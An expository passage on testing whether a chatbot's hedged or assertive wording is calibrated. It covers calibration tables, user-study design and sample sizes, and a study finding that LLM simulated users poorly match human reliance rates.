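Making a model sound more or less certain in all its answers gives it no new information about which ones are wrong. Suppose half the questions a chatbot gets are about common boilers, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about rare ones, where it is right 50% of the time. The table shows how certain its answers sound under different changes of tone.

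| | Common boilers (90% right) | Rare boilers (50% right) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 90% | 70% | 0.10 |
| More cautious everywhere | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| More assertive everywhere | 95% | 95% | 0.25 |
| More cautious about rare boilers only | 90% | 50% | 0 |

The original chatbot sounds too certain about rare boilers, and users might reasonably complain. If the developer responds by making every answer more cautious, the calibration error doubles, because the answers about common boilers now sound much too doubtful. Making every answer assertive is even worse, because users can no longer tell from the wording which kind of boiler the chatbot is more reliable on.

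Even a method that uses the model's own confidence can make it hedge too much. After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning with hedges worked into the sentence, 94 of 932 answers were less faithful than before. The largest drops were on questions where the model had high internal confidence but training had made it over-hedge. An average improvement can therefore hide losses on the answers that users most need stated plainly.

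### A test procedure

A developer can start with pairs of answers that differ only in posture. For the boiler chatbot, the developer might take 200 answers, half of them right, and write each one with and without the new hedges. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should check that both versions make the same claims and recommend the same action. Each participant then sees one version, chosen at random, and decides whether to accept the answer, reject it or look it up.

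This shows the effect of the wording, but training may change more than a model's wording. Training with LACIE added details to the answers, and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reduced accuracy somewhat. The developer should therefore also ask the old and new models the same questions and compare their complete answers.

Accuracy, wording and user behaviour need separate scores, because an improvement in one can come at the expense of another.

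| | What to record | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers, wrong answers and refusals, each as a share of all questions | Fewer errors only because the model declines more |
| Wording | How certain readers think each answer sounds, and how well this matches and separates right and wrong answers | The same hedge on everything |
| Behaviour | Acceptance of right answers, acceptance of wrong answers, and how often people check | Hedges that people ignore, or that put them off right answers |

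Ratings of trust are worth collecting too, but they can't replace the behavioural scores.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect matters. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers now and the developer wants to be able to detect a fall to 50%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each version needs about:

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 decisions about wrong answers

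A test needs more decisions in total if each person makes several, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. LACIE's test, with about 40 wrong answers per version, could detect only a very large change.

The test should vary the stakes. The developer can ask about the same pump twice, once when a mistake would cost £12 and once when it would cost £120. If the model is 80% confident, the sample specification requires a plain answer in the first case and a hedged one in the second. The model's confidence should be the same in both. Questions with confidence close to a threshold are the most informative, because a model that hedges at random will often get them wrong. Participants should also have something to lose. For example, they could lose part of a bonus if they accept a wrong answer and a smaller part if they check.

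Testing whether a posture lasts requires conversations with several turns. In some, the user should repeat an objection without adding anything, and the model should keep its answer. In others, she should offer a new fact, such as the number on the old pump's label, and the model should reconsider. She can also ask for a summary later. If the model first said "probably the 15-60", the summary should still say "probably". Other conversations should have the model ask clarifying questions and then make a faulty recommendation, to test whether answering the questions makes people less careful.

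The developer needs to repeat these tests after every model update, even if the specification hasn't changed, because the share of right answers at each level of confidence may have. Measuring that share accurately takes many questions. If 75 of 100 answers at a given level of confidence are right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 83%. With 400 answers, the margin shrinks to about 4 percentage points either way.

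If a language model scores the wording, its version should stay fixed between tests. Otherwise, a change in the scores could come from the scoring model rather than the model being tested. Automated scoring is fairly cheap. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 to have GPT-5 score one model on roughly 1,000 questions, including 20 comparisons per question to estimate that model's confidence. Human participants cost much more, so researchers may be tempted to simulate them as well.

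### Simulated users

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026), Wang and Hu tested whether language models could replace the participants in *REL-A.I.*, the trivia experiments that showed only the opening words of each reply. They used its 90 printed questions on five subjects, told each simulated user which subject the assistant specialised in, and asked it whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up. They compared the results with the published reliance rates for the 50 original participants.

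The table shows the share of answers relied on, averaged across the five subjects. The researchers read the probabilities that Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 72B gave to each choice, but had Phi 3.5 mini write its decisions.

| | Strengtheners | Moderate phrases | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral Small | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% |
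| Phi 3.5 mini | 93.4% | 93.3% | 77.0% |

Mistral Small came closest to the human rates but was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. People relied on strengtheners 77 points more often than on hedges, while for Mistral Small the gap was 32 points. A developer who used it to test a new hedge would therefore have seen less than half the real effect. With Phi 3.5 mini, the same developer might have concluded that users mostly ignore hedges.

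The simulated users were also poor at predicting how reliance varies with subject matter. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

Small technical choices also affected the answers. Swapping the order of the two options moved the average rates by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model. Giving Phi 3.5 mini a variety of personalities brought its overall rates closer to the human ones but increased its errors about differences between subjects. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a simulated user tuned to get one result right will get another right.

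The study tested no leading commercial model, and the researchers had to reconstruct part of the design because *REL-A.I.* did not publish individual decisions or which phrase went with which question. A better model or a different task might give closer agreement, but a developer would need human results to find out, and would need new ones after changing the interface or the kind of question.

Simulated readers can still be useful before the human test. Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 72B ranked strengtheners as the most certain, then moderate phrases, then hedges, so such models might catch a new phrase that sounds far more certain than intended. They can also provide a training signal, as LACIE's listener did, provided people judge the finished model. The rewriting method hasn't yet been tested on people, so its gains show only how three language models interpret hedges. We don't yet know whether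 it would lead users to accept fewer wrong answers.
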